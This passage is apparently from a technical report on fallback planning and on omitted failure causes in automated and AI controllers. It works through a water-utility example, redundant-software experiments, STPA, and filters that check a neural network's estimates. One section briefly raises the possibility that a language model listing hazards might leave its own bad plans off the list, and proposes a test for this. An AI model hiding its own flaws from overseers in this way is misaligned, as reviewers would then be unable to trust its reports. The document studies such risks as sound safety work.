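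NRC's *Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013) describes what this calculation left out. The regulator's staff had judged that fires, floods and earthquakes were unlikely to cut off the grid supply and that existing rules protected plants well enough, so plants did not have to include them. At sites with several reactors, the blackout rule assumed that only one would lose power. No plant had to plan for a blackout longer than 16 hours. In 2011 a tsunami cut the alternating-current power to five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The American rule didn't apply there, but the accident showed that an omitted cause could make the assumptions about duration and the number of reactors wrong at the same time.

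The inputs can also go out of date. The rule does not require a plant to recalculate the duration once the regulator has accepted it, although NRC guidance for reviewers calls for this if the underlying assumptions change. One input, the mix of causes, has shifted. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2022) attributes 45 per cent of losses of grid supply at US nuclear plants in 2007–2021 to weather, compared with 20 per cent in the previous twenty years. Weather may not cause more outages than before, since other causes may have declined, but a plan based on the old mix will have the wrong duration if storm damage takes longer to repair than switching errors.

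### What a missing cause does to the plan

Most obviously, planners expect too few calls. If updates to the pumping controller cause one extra stoppage every ten years, the crew goes out twice a decade instead of once, and the town loses its supply 0.002 times a year instead of 0.001. The plan still works, since one crew can easily handle that many calls.

A longer outage is harder for a utility to cope with. A technician can replace a failed circuit board in a day, but if the fault is in an update, the utility may have to wait for the supplier to find and correct it. If that takes a week, pumping by hand will require 21 eight-hour shifts instead of 3.

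A silent failure gives no warning. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, lists "failure to signal" among the ways an AI-based system can fail, meaning that it recognises a hazard correctly but sends no alert. With the utility's stuck level sensor, the controller would not recognise the hazard at all. The first people to notice might be customers whose taps run dry, and by then the six hours would have passed.

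Drift can also shorten the time a crew has to respond to an ordinary stoppage. A controller that trims the tank reserve after every week without a shortage might eventually leave four hours' supply instead of six. The alarm still sounds when the controller stops, but a crew that takes five hours would now arrive too late. If the chance of arriving late rose from 0.008 to 0.03, ordinary stoppages alone would cause 0.0032 losses of supply a year, more than three times the original estimate.

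Common-cause failures can also disable the controller and its fallback together if they share equipment. A crew may read the tank level from the controller's own sensor, rely on the same demand data, receive alarms over the same network or draw power from the same supply. A backup controller may come from the same supplier and run the same version of the software. If one stoppage in twenty also disabled manual operation, the frequency of losing supply would be

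0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006 a year,

six times the estimate, even though the fallback works as planned in the other nineteen.

Bad conditions can cause both the controller and the fallback plan to fail, even when they share no equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI in critical infrastructure can handle uncertainty that fits a statistical pattern but struggles with cascading failures and crises outside its training assumptions. If they are right, a learned pumping controller is most likely to fail during an event such as a regional flood, when roads are closed and the crew is already busy.

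The plant may also have changed to suit the controller. Over ten years the utility might remove the hand switches from the pump house, fit pumps that need constant small adjustments and run the tank at a lower level because the controller manages the level so well. Each change is reasonable, but together they can make it impossible to run the system the old way. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect something similar across US infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, they argue that as AI gradually displaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course, and that delay will make reversal more expensive. This is a forecast, but the utility can check whether its own plant still works without the controller by trying to run the pumps by hand.

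A shared cause can strike many sites at once. Suppose ten towns share three emergency crews. If each town's controller stops independently, for one day every ten years, more than three will almost never be down together. But if a supplier's faulty update stops all ten on the same night, seven towns will have no crew. Something similar happened to US states at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, though the cause was a surge in claims rather than a software fault. The RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) says states had to bring programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running, because the systems used COBOL, an old programming language that few younger programmers had learned. A state that planned only for its own emergency could easily have counted on the same retired programmers as its neighbours.

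### The water utility with silent drift included

The original estimate covered only stoppages that set off an alarm: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 losses of supply a year. Now suppose the controller also drifts silently out of step with the tank 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years, and that in half of these cases the crew starts pumping too late. The total is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001 + 0.010 = 0.011 a year.

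The utility now expects to lose supply about once in 90 years instead of once in 1,000. Silent drift accounts for only one in six controller failures but ten in eleven losses of supply.

The utility has money for one improvement. It could cut the failure rate of the manual response to ordinary stoppages from 0.01 to 0.005, perhaps with a second crew and a louder alarm. Or it could cut the chance of a late response to silent drift from 0.5 to 0.1, perhaps by installing a separate float gauge in the tank with its own alarm.

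| Investment | Losses per year, silent drift omitted | Losses per year, silent drift included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Better response to stoppages | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |
| Earlier response to silent drift | 0.001 | 0.003 |

If the estimate omits silent drift, the second crew halves the risk by improving the response to stoppages, and the float gauge does not reduce it, so the analyst recommends the second crew. If silent drift is included, the second crew reduces the risk by less than 5 per cent and the gauge reduces it by 73 per cent. The omission therefore leads the analyst to underestimate the risk and recommend spending money on the less effective measure.

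Leaving out silent drift slightly lowers the first term in Srivastava and Sah's expected-loss formula, from 0.12 failures a year to 0.1. The error is much larger in the second term, which describes the fallback and is the chance that a failure becomes a loss of supply. That chance averages 0.011 / 0.12, or about 0.09, but the incomplete estimate is 0.01.

Srivastava and Sah also derive a rule for dividing a budget between preventing failures and stopping them from causing harm. The last dollar spent on each should reduce the expected loss by the same amount. They argue that organisations currently spend too much on improving their models and too little on oversight, but their own example doesn't quite support this. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah calculate that stronger oversight would have reduced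 the expected loss to $74 million, while better testing, a form of prevention, would have reduced it to $45 million. However, they assumed the inputs, and different assumptions could make oversight the better choice.

The water utility could likewise try to prevent silent drift, for example by calibrating the level sensor more often. Halving the frequency of drift would reduce the total to 0.006 a year, but prevention would have to eliminate four fifths of the cases to reduce the total as much as the gauge does.

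### When the choice reverses

The second crew saves 0.0005 losses of supply a year whatever happens with silent drift. The float gauge saves the frequency of silent drift times the reduction in late responses, which is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The gauge is therefore the better choice by a factor of 16, and changing one assumption at a time shows how much room there is:

| Assumption | Figure used | The second crew is better if the figure is |
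|---|---|---|
| Silent drifts per year | 0.02 | below 0.00125 (once in 800 years) |
| Reduction in the chance of a late response | 0.4 | below 0.025 |
| Ordinary stoppages per year | 0.1 | above 1.6 |
| Chance that manual response to a stoppage fails | 0.01 | above 0.16 |
| Cost of the gauge relative to the second crew | equal | more than 16 times as much (comparing risk reduction per dollar) |

Smaller changes can also reverse the choice when combined. If silent drift happens once in 200 years and the gauge reduces late responses only from 0.5 to 0.4, the two investments save the same amount. The gauge could also do harm if it raised so many false alarms that staff began to ignore real ones. Its benefit would disappear once they missed about 8 per cent of the alarms for ordinary stoppages, up from 0.2 per cent.

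The utility can't reliably estimate the most important figure, the rate of silent drift, from its own records. If silent drift happens 0.02 times a year, there is a 67 per cent chance that twenty years of records contain no case of it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than once in 800 years would take about 2,400 years without a case, and someone would have to be certain of noticing every one. But if the gauge works about as well as expected, the engineers only have to judge whether silent drift happens more often than once in 800 years. Most engineers would probably judge that it does for a sensor exposed to damp, limescale and changing demand.

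### Switching the controller off and running without it

An operator at the utility can stop the controller in seconds, but if nobody can then run the pumps, the town still runs out of water in six hours. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a 2026 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, calls the ability to stop or overrule the machine "human override" and the ability to continue the essential work afterwards "operational fallback". An organisation can have human override without operational fallback if its operators no longer practise the task or its procedures depend on the automated analysis always being available.

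The article proposes reducing an AI system's authority in steps as confidence in it falls. The system first loses permission to act and can only make recommendations. Later, operators receive the raw information without the system's interpretation, and finally they switch to manual or other set procedures. This way, operators keep some help while they take over, instead of losing all automation at once. Restoring authority would be a separate decision, so repairing a data feed would not automatically restore the system's permissions.

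The hard part is knowing when to take the first step. Staff can reduce a system's authority when sensors disagree or a data feed fails, because those problems are visible. In a silent failure, the only sensor may be the faulty one, and the system's stated confidence may be as wrong as its output. The article argues for the scheme without testing it, but suggests a useful exercise in which operators are told that the AI is still running but that they can no longer trust its recommendations, to see whether essential work continues. Most drills presumably begin with an alarm, and this one would test what people do without one. A later section covers experiments on how well operators take over.

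### Four fallbacks compared

No single fallback handles every kind of change. The table below lists the changes each fallback would handle at the water utility, inferred from what that fallback depends on.

| Change | Earlier software version | Simpler controller | Manual operation | Safe shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update or retraining | Works if the utility has kept a good version | Works unless it received the same update | Works | Works |
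| Wrong setting | Works only if the old settings return too | Works if it has its own settings | Works | Works |
| Supplier's new model version | Works only if the supplier still runs the old model | Works if it does not call the model | Works | Works |
| Sensor drift | Fails, because it reads the same sensor | Works only with its own sensor | Works only with a separate gauge | Works only if a separate sensor triggers it |
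| Demand has grown | Often fails, because it suits the old demand | Works if its margins are wide | Works if the crew can keep up | Works |
| Several controllers interacting | May fail in the same way | Works if it ignores the neighbouring zone's pressure | Works if crews talk to each other | May shift the load to the other zone |
| Plant altered to suit the controller | Fails if it predates the alteration | Works only if engineers have adapted it | May be impossible | Works if the shutdown equipment is still there |
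| Every site affected at once | Works, since copies cost little | Works if it comes from another supplier | Fails for lack of crews | Works, but every town loses its pumping |

Going back to an earlier version is quick and easy, and it suits a bad update that staff notice the same day. It works poorly for gradual change, because the earlier version dates from the same time as the assumptions that no longer hold. Someone also has to know which version was the last good one. If a learning controller has been trimming the tank reserve for a year, it could be any of fifty versions. Valiaveedu recommends mapping how each round of self-learning differs from the original controller, which would narrow the search.

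A simpler controller might start the pumps when the tank is 60 per cent full and stop them at 90. It would waste electricity, but an engineer could check it in an afternoon. Valiaveedu calls this kind of parallel, rule-based system a "Guardian Angel". A switch hands control to it when the risk rises, so engineers have less need to examine the complicated controller in detail. The proposal is conceptual, has no failure data, and relies heavily on the switch. If the switch estimates risk from the same level sensor that the main controller uses, both will fail when that sensor sticks.

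Manual operation can handle the widest range of failures, because people can respond to causes that nobody foresaw, but it also decays fastest without maintenance. RAND recommends written procedures, regular drills, recertification and a paid reserve of trained workers. It warns that documents cannot capture everything experienced workers know, citing nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of certain weapons materials and could not replicate a component made in the 1970s and 1980s. RAND also concedes that spare workers look unproductive until there is an emergency.

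Safe shutdown works in most rows because it requires so little, but it protects the equipment and stops the service. With the pumps off, the town has six hours of water. For some systems, shutting down doesn't end the danger. A reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown, and removing that heat for long takes electricity. The three reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, and then lost their cooling.

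### When a fallback doesn't need a complete list

A serious objection to this concern is that if the fallback can cover any loss of the controller, planners don't need to know the causes. A crew that can run the pumps indefinitely doesn't need to know whether the controller stopped because of a failed chip, a bad update or rodent damage.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, moved partly towards this view after Fukushima. Its 2012 order, as the NRC describes it, requires plants to assume that alternating-current power will not come back and to cover every reactor on the site indefinitely. Plants use installed equipment first, then portable equipment kept on site, then help from outside. The order replaces a calculated duration with an open-ended one, so an error in the expected frequency of floods no longer makes the plan too short. The commissioners still told staff to identify and resolve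 ways the new strategies themselves could fail.

The older rule contained a limited version of the same idea. It allows a plant to rely on an alternative power source. If a test shows that the source can supply the shutdown equipment within ten minutes, the plant does not have to calculate how long it could cope without power. The source must be available in good time, have enough capacity, share as few causes of failure as possible with the normal supplies, and not normally be connected to them.

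A similar standard for controllers would require that somebody notice the loss, that the fallback start in time, and that the fallback be independent of whatever disabled the controller. In the water example, if silent drift met all three conditions, the crew would handle it as well as an ordinary stoppage, and the total would be 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012 losses of supply a year. Leaving drift out would then make the estimate only 0.0002 too low. If half of the responses come too late, the same omission makes it 0.01 too low, which is fifty times as much.

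A blackout meets the first condition because everyone notices when the power fails, but silent failures don't meet it, which limits how far the nuclear example applies. Planners can still prepare for silent failures without listing their causes, by monitoring the result instead of the controller. A separate gauge that sounds an alarm when the tank falls below half will detect the problem whether the cause is a stuck sensor, a bad setting or something nobody has thought of. The crew then has only until the tank runs out, so the alarm level has to be high enough to give a slow crew time to respond in bad conditions.

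Engineers can partly check whether a fallback is independent of its controller by listing what the two share. This is manageable for someone with the wiring diagrams, the network plan and the supplier contracts, whereas listing everything that could go wrong with the controller is hopeless. A utility that shares its emergency crews with nine other towns has to include the crews. The list will miss some connections, particularly those inside a supplier's own systems.

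## Experiments with redundant programs and with risk analysts

A utility can list the wiring, networks and suppliers that a controller shares with its backup, but it can't list the mistakes that two programming teams are both likely to make. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would by chance, and experiments have measured how much more often.

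### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the best-known test, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

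The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If the radar detected something unusual every ten minutes, a million such inputs would correspond to about twenty years of service.

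To test independence, the researchers took each program's own failure rate, pᵢ, and worked out how often an input should defeat more than one program by chance:

P(more than one fails) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Here P₀ is the probability that no program fails, the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently at the observed rates, at least two would fail together on about 126 inputs in a million. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

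| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Failures in some pairs of programs were much more closely linked than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Many other pairs never failed together.

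About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second program failed only on inputs where the first also failed.

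### Students, small programs and a single specification

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several separately written versions of a program run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

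The critics complained of "classroom programmers" and a casual process. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that their own programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience. This single case is little evidence about professionals in general.

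The critics were right that one small problem can't represent all software. The specification was six pages long and the programs ran to a few hundred lines. Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment can still refute the claim that separate development guarantees independence, because one counterexample is enough, but it can't provide a beta factor for a different controller.

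Avizienis also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with a 64-page specification, in which identical faults were rare. But the UCLA team counted faults and did not publish how often the programs failed together, and different faults can still cause failures on the same input. The longer specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The best evidence came from NASA, which had 20 programs written at four universities by a method close to the one UCLA recommended. A team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested these programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

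The critics were at least partly right that a stricter process would reduce shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably make little difference. Larger changes seem to have helped more. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that UCLA's six-language experiment had strict rules for answering programmers' questions and announcing corrections, and that only two of its 93 faults were common faults from the specification. The next experiment to use the method had no such faults left after acceptance testing.

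### Errors that stay hidden until conditions change

Bishop also notes that the missile problem itself may have inflated the factor of ten. Suppose a program starts the utility's pumps if the tank is low, the pressure is low, or the morning peak is about to begin. If the program wrongly calculates that the tank is low, nobody can see the error while the pressure is low, because the pumps should be running anyway. The error shows only when the other conditions are all false, which happens at the same time for every program because they all receive the same inputs.

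Suppose two programs get the tank condition wrong independently, with probabilities a and b, and the other conditions are all false with probability P₀. The programs then visibly fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together with probability abP₀. Someone who saw only the outputs and assumed independence would predict abP₀², so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as predicted. If the other conditions are all false one time in twenty, joint failures are 20 times as common as predicted, even though the programmers made unrelated mistakes.

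The missile specification has many "or" conditions, and Bishop estimates that masking could raise its joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred. He suggests that this specification may be close to a worst case. Programs for inertial guidance and automatic landing leave little scope for masking, but shared failures still limited the benefit of redundancy there. Control logic with many alternative triggers, such as the pumping example, probably resembles the missile problem more closely.

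In the NASA programs, two quite different faults often caused failures at the same time because both were in the module that detects broken sensors. Both faults could show whenever a sensor's status changed and the module had to process the change. This is a problem for a utility that installs a second controller to guard against bad sensor readings, because both controllers could fail at the same time when a sensor breaks.

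Two programs can also fail together less often than chance would predict. In a follow-up to a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program, researchers switched on faults in pairs. Some pairs caused joint failures thousands of times more often than chance, while others almost never failed together. In the second group, one program's wrong answer was always "1" and the other's was always "0", so both could not be wrong at the same time. Littlewood and Miller's theory had allowed for this.

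### How much redundancy helped

Diverse software can still be worth the money. In the missile experiment, majority voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 to 0.00004, according to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have understated the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 40.

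Other experiments give different averages. Bishop reports a fourfold improvement for the NASA programs and a thirteenfold one for a set of flight-control programs, rising to 58-fold if the voting system also corrected errors. The table in Knight and Leveson's reply implies about a thirtyfold improvement for the NASA programs, so the average depends a good deal on how researchers calculate it. Individual trios also varied widely. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible NASA trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while one trio in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. A plant that installs one trio has no simple way to tell how many failures it will mask.

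Voting helps most when the programs are already good. If each program has a probability p of containing no faults, the chance that at least two out of three are free of faults is

p²(3 − 2p).

At p = 0.5 the formula also gives 0.5, so three programs are no better than one by this measure. At p = 0.9 it gives 0.97, and the chance of a bad outcome falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that faulty programs always fail together.

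The largest body of data comes from a programming contest. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) draws on more than 2.5 million programs submitted from around the world to a website with over 1,500 problems. A related paper, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008), uses 36,123 programs written for just one of those problems. With so many attempts at the same task, the researchers could plot how hard each input was, which Eckhardt and Lee had only been able to treat theoretically. A few common bugs accounted for most of the pattern.

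For reliable programs, pairing reduced the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the faults that remained in better programs were more alike, and safety engineers use only the better ones. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, pairing them would reduce the probability by a factor of 10,000, which is 100 times the average reduction van der Meulen found. Writing the two programs in different languages added little, at least among C, C++ and Pascal.

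Van der Meulen also tested run-time checks, in which a program looks for implausible results in its own output. These helped much less, and much less consistently, than a second program, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the faults programmers had actually made. Contest programs are short, and programmers could resubmit after the website told them an answer was wrong, so none of these factors applies directly to a pumping controller.

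Comparing the outputs of two programs can reveal a disagreement but not which program is right. That is enough for a system with a safe state or a good fallback. Knight and Leveson cite the Airbus A310, whose flap controls disconnect if two programs differ by too much for too long, since the aircraft can land safely without those controls. The utility could likewise call out its crew when a pair of programs disagrees, which would turn some silent failures into ordinary stoppages with an alarm.

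Diverse programs are also useful before anyone installs them. Engineers can feed the same inputs to all the versions and investigate every difference. This method found 31 of 33 faults in a rerun of the three-country reactor project, but only 18 of 27 in the missile programs, partly because the testers there relied on a majority vote and so missed cases in which the majority was wrong.

Adding more programs cannot remove faults that come from the specification. In the three-country project, every fault that remained in the finished programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Bishop suggests that money may be better spent on diversity at a higher level, such as a second protection system that works on a different principle. The float gauge at the water utility provides this kind of diversity.

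Language models have made it easy to produce separate versions of a program, which reopens the question of whether such versions fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, and they apply it to 224 problems, twelve models and five programming languages. Twelve models may be less diverse than twelve people if the models learned from much of the same code.

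### Lists of failures that don't match

Risk analysts, like programmers, can work separately and still overlook the same thing. After advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) complained that nobody understood well enough how digital systems fail, NRC staff consulted a panel of experts and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found eleven different sets of failure modes and merged them into a single generic list in *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls*.

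The staff then advised against using the list to judge whether a system is safe. A particular system might fail in ways that were on none of the eleven lists, and some of the listed failures might never occur in it. The staff also examined six versions of a method for working out what each possible software fault would do, and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them. Comparing lists can reveal what one group left out only if another group included it, for much the same reason that a vote among programs misses the mistakes they share.

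Analysts who agree on the list still have to choose the numbers. In the Nordic research project *MODIG*, Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2016) report that risk models of real nuclear plants either omit software failures or include them in a very simple way. The usual figure is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The only basis they could find for this figure was a standard statement that nobody should claim a lower one.

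Bäckström and colleagues' own method separates two kinds of software failure. A "fatal" failure stops the processor, so people notice it and operating records are informative. One make of protection system had run for 44 million processor-hours without a fatal failure, and the team used this record to estimate a rate of about 1.1 failures per 100 million hours. A "non-fatal" failure is silent, because the processor keeps running but gives the wrong output. The team assumed that at least 95 per cent of failures in the application software, which carries out the plant's own functions, are non-fatal. They say that there are too few records to estimate the rate of these failures and that an observer may find them very hard to spot.

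The analysts therefore start from one failure in a million demands and multiply by a factor for how complex the software is and how thoroughly its makers checked it. Each step on either scale changes the estimate tenfold, so two analysts who differ by one step in the same direction on both scales will get estimates for the same software that differ by a factor of 100. Across the whole table, estimates range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. The method at least shows where analysts use judgement, which the customary 1 in 10,000 does not. But the best-supported estimate is still the one for failures that are obvious when they happen.

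### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) produces the list differently. Nancy Leveson, who worked on the missile experiment, later developed the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using STPA look for commands that could be unsafe, whether or not anything has broken, whereas those using a fault tree look for parts that could break.

The analyst first states the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. For the water utility, the loss is a town without water, and the hazard is a tank too low to last until a crew arrives.

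The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The controller commands the pumps and receives the tank level from the sensor. Engineers, who choose the controller's settings, are above it in the drawing. The supplier is also above it, because an update changes what the controller does.

The third step takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which underlie the finer scheme that Zhang and colleagues used for digital controls. For the command "start the pumps" they might be:

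| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The tank is low and the pumps stay off. |
| Given when it does harm | The pumps start while a crew is repairing an open main. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pumps start after the morning peak has emptied the tank. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pumps stop at half full on the eve of a hot day. |

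In the last step, the analyst looks for ways each of these could happen. The pumps might stay off because a motor has burnt out, the level sensor is stuck, the controller has learned to keep a smaller reserve, or a new forecasting model predicts rain. In the last two cases, every component works as designed. Such cases don't fit naturally into a fault tree, but STPA leads the analyst directly to them.

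The same four questions apply to the supplier's command "install this update". The supplier might fail to send a needed correction, send a faulty one, send one during a drought, or stop halfway through the installation. STPA can therefore treat a change to the controller as an event inside the system, but only if the analyst included the supplier in the drawing made in the second step. Otherwise, updates will be missing from the list, just as with a fault tree.

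STPA gives no probabilities. Its supporters see this as honest, since a software failure rate based on little evidence can make a serious hazard look negligible. They add that engineers can often remove a hazard without knowing how often it occurs. PRA practitioners answer that budgets are limited and a long list of unsafe commands doesn't show which to deal with first. Bäckström and colleagues say it is mostly agreed that software failures can and should be given probabilities, and that the dispute is over how to estimate them.

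The water example suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. STPA is suited to adding silent drift to the list, and a rough PRA is then good enough for choosing between the second crew and the float gauge. Idaho National Laboratory similarly combines the methods in a framework that links hazard analysis to estimates of reliability and consequences.

### Language models as analysts

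STPA produces a lot of tables, so it is tempting to give the work to a language model. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the Idaho team's trials of this with OpenAI's GPT models. The team started with a car's emergency braking system, then tried one channel of the protection system for the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. Given reference documents, the models listed losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios. For the reactor, the team also had to supply a dictionary explaining the control structure. A third trial used GPT to assess whether a protection system had enough diversity and enough separate layers of defence.

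Shorthill and colleagues present their analyses as demonstrations of method, based on limited design information. Such demonstrations can show that a model can fill in the tables, but to learn what it leaves out, researchers would need to test it on a system whose hazards they already knew and have human analysts work from the same documents. The models in these trials are also more than two years old, so their mistakes may not be a good guide to what current models would miss.

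Even a good tool can lead to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output so much that one searches less for other information or for errors. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, considers this bias in reviewers who read AI summaries and automated checks of safety documents. They may follow a wrong finding or overlook a problem because the tool didn't mention it. The second mistake would add to completeness uncertainty, and the finished assessment would not show it.

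Most of the evidence is from medicine. In a randomised study of written cases across 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when the advice came with an explanation, but the difference between these two drops was not statistically significant. In another study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers deliberately made the computer's interpretation wrong.

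If the figures from the first study carried over to risk analysis, AI help would improve the average result as long as the advice was flawed in fewer than about 20 to 28 per cent of cases. But the average is a poor guide here, because a tool that tends to leave out supplier updates would do so at every utility that used it, and the reviewers at each one would be less likely to notice.

Stein accepts that safety reviewers, unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, have months to think and several colleagues to check their work, and that this helps. He also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation. He expects problems to develop more slowly there, as reviewers get used to a reliable tool and lose practice at working without it. Extra reviewers may also help less than hoped. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at catching irregularities that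 the automation had failed to flag. However, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds.

Stein recommends independent verification and occasional reviews done entirely by hand. In the easiest version, analysts would write their own list of hazards before opening the machine's list. Comparing the two would show what each one left out and, over time, build a record of omissions that a demonstration can't provide.

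The problem is harder if a utility uses the same language model to plan its pumping and to list what could go wrong, because the model might leave its own bad plans off the list. Researchers could test for this by giving the model two descriptions of one plant, identical except that a language model controls the pumps in one and an ordinary program does in the other. They would count how often "the controller makes a plausible but wrong plan" appears in each list, and give human analysts the same two descriptions for comparison. Using a second company's model to write the list helps only to the extent that the two models miss different risks.

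## Experiments with learned controllers and with operators who take over

The programs in the missile experiment and the programming contest stayed the same throughout their tests, and so did the mix of inputs. Researchers can deliberately change the conditions for a learned controller by training it on one set of cases and running it on another. They use simulators because a mistake on a working reactor or grid could do real damage.

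### A fuel temperature nobody can measure

Shorthill and colleagues used a computer model of EBR-II, a sodium-cooled research reactor in Idaho, to test part of an experimental control system for the reactor. The part they tested is a neural network that estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from the coolant temperature above the core and the total coolant flow. Operators generally can't measure the peak temperature because obstructions in the fuel bundle limit where sensors can go. A wrong estimate could therefore easily go unnoticed, since there would be no instrument reading to check it against.

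The team trained the network on 125 simulated incidents in which one of the two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. They then tested it on three sets of 255 new incidents. One set resembled the training data, one included hotter fuel, and one had colder fuel. Each incident lasted 200 seconds and produced 2,000 estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10°C.

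A filter checked every estimate by measuring how close the case was to the training data. Suppose a case matches three training examples except that its temperature reading is d degrees away from theirs. Under the settings for the main test, its score is

0.2^(d/10),

which is 0.53 at 4 degrees and 0.45 at 5. The filter rejects anything below 0.5, and the control system then has to use some other method. The comparison includes the estimate itself, so a familiar pair of readings still scores close to zero if the network gives a temperature that never went with such readings in training.

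| Test set | Wrong estimates by the network | Estimates the filter rejected | Wrong estimates the filter accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 16% | 25% | 0 |
| Hotter | 21% | 68% | 0 |
| Colder | 24% | 59% | 0 |

The report's tables are inconsistent in places for the hotter and colder sets, so the error rates for those two sets are less certain than the rejection rates.

Accepting no wrong estimates out of 1.5 million is a good result, but the fallback has to cover every rejection. The fallback would be in use a quarter of the time in familiar conditions and two thirds of the time in the hotter incidents. A planner who looked only at the first row would provide well under half the fallback needed for the hotter incidents.

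The filter rejected many correct estimates, including 46 per cent of the correct ones in the colder set. Shorthill and colleagues defend this by arguing that an estimate may be right by coincidence if no similar training data supports it. They concede that the filter would be a poor match for a network that had learned the underlying physics, because it would reject good answers outside the training range.

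The perfect record also depends on the settings. When the team tuned the filter to reject as few correct estimates as possible while still accepting no wrong ones in the training data, the allowed distances grew by 14 to 34 per cent. On the similar test set, the tuned filter then accepted about 500 wrong estimates according to the text, or about 8,000 based on the error rate in the accompanying table. The team concludes that developers should leave a margin and not simply optimise.

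### When the sensor drifts

The same study simulated a pump failure with a drifting sensor, whose coolant temperature reading rose by an extra 0.1°C every second until it was 20°C too high. The network made 1,310 wrong estimates, and the filter rejected all of them. It also rejected 376 of the 691 correct ones, so the control system had a usable estimate 16 per cent of the time.

The filter has no memory, so it can't detect drift directly. It rejects combinations of readings that are missing from the training data. This works well for the reactor because temperature and flow are correlated, so a high temperature at an ordinary flow stands out. The team assumed that only one input drifts at a time.

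The water utility's stuck level sensor would be harder to catch because "nearly full" is one of the most common readings in the training data. Adding the pump status and the town's demand as inputs might not help, since a full tank with idle pumps and high demand is normal at any one moment. It is abnormal only if it lasts all morning, and a filter that processes each moment separately can't detect that.

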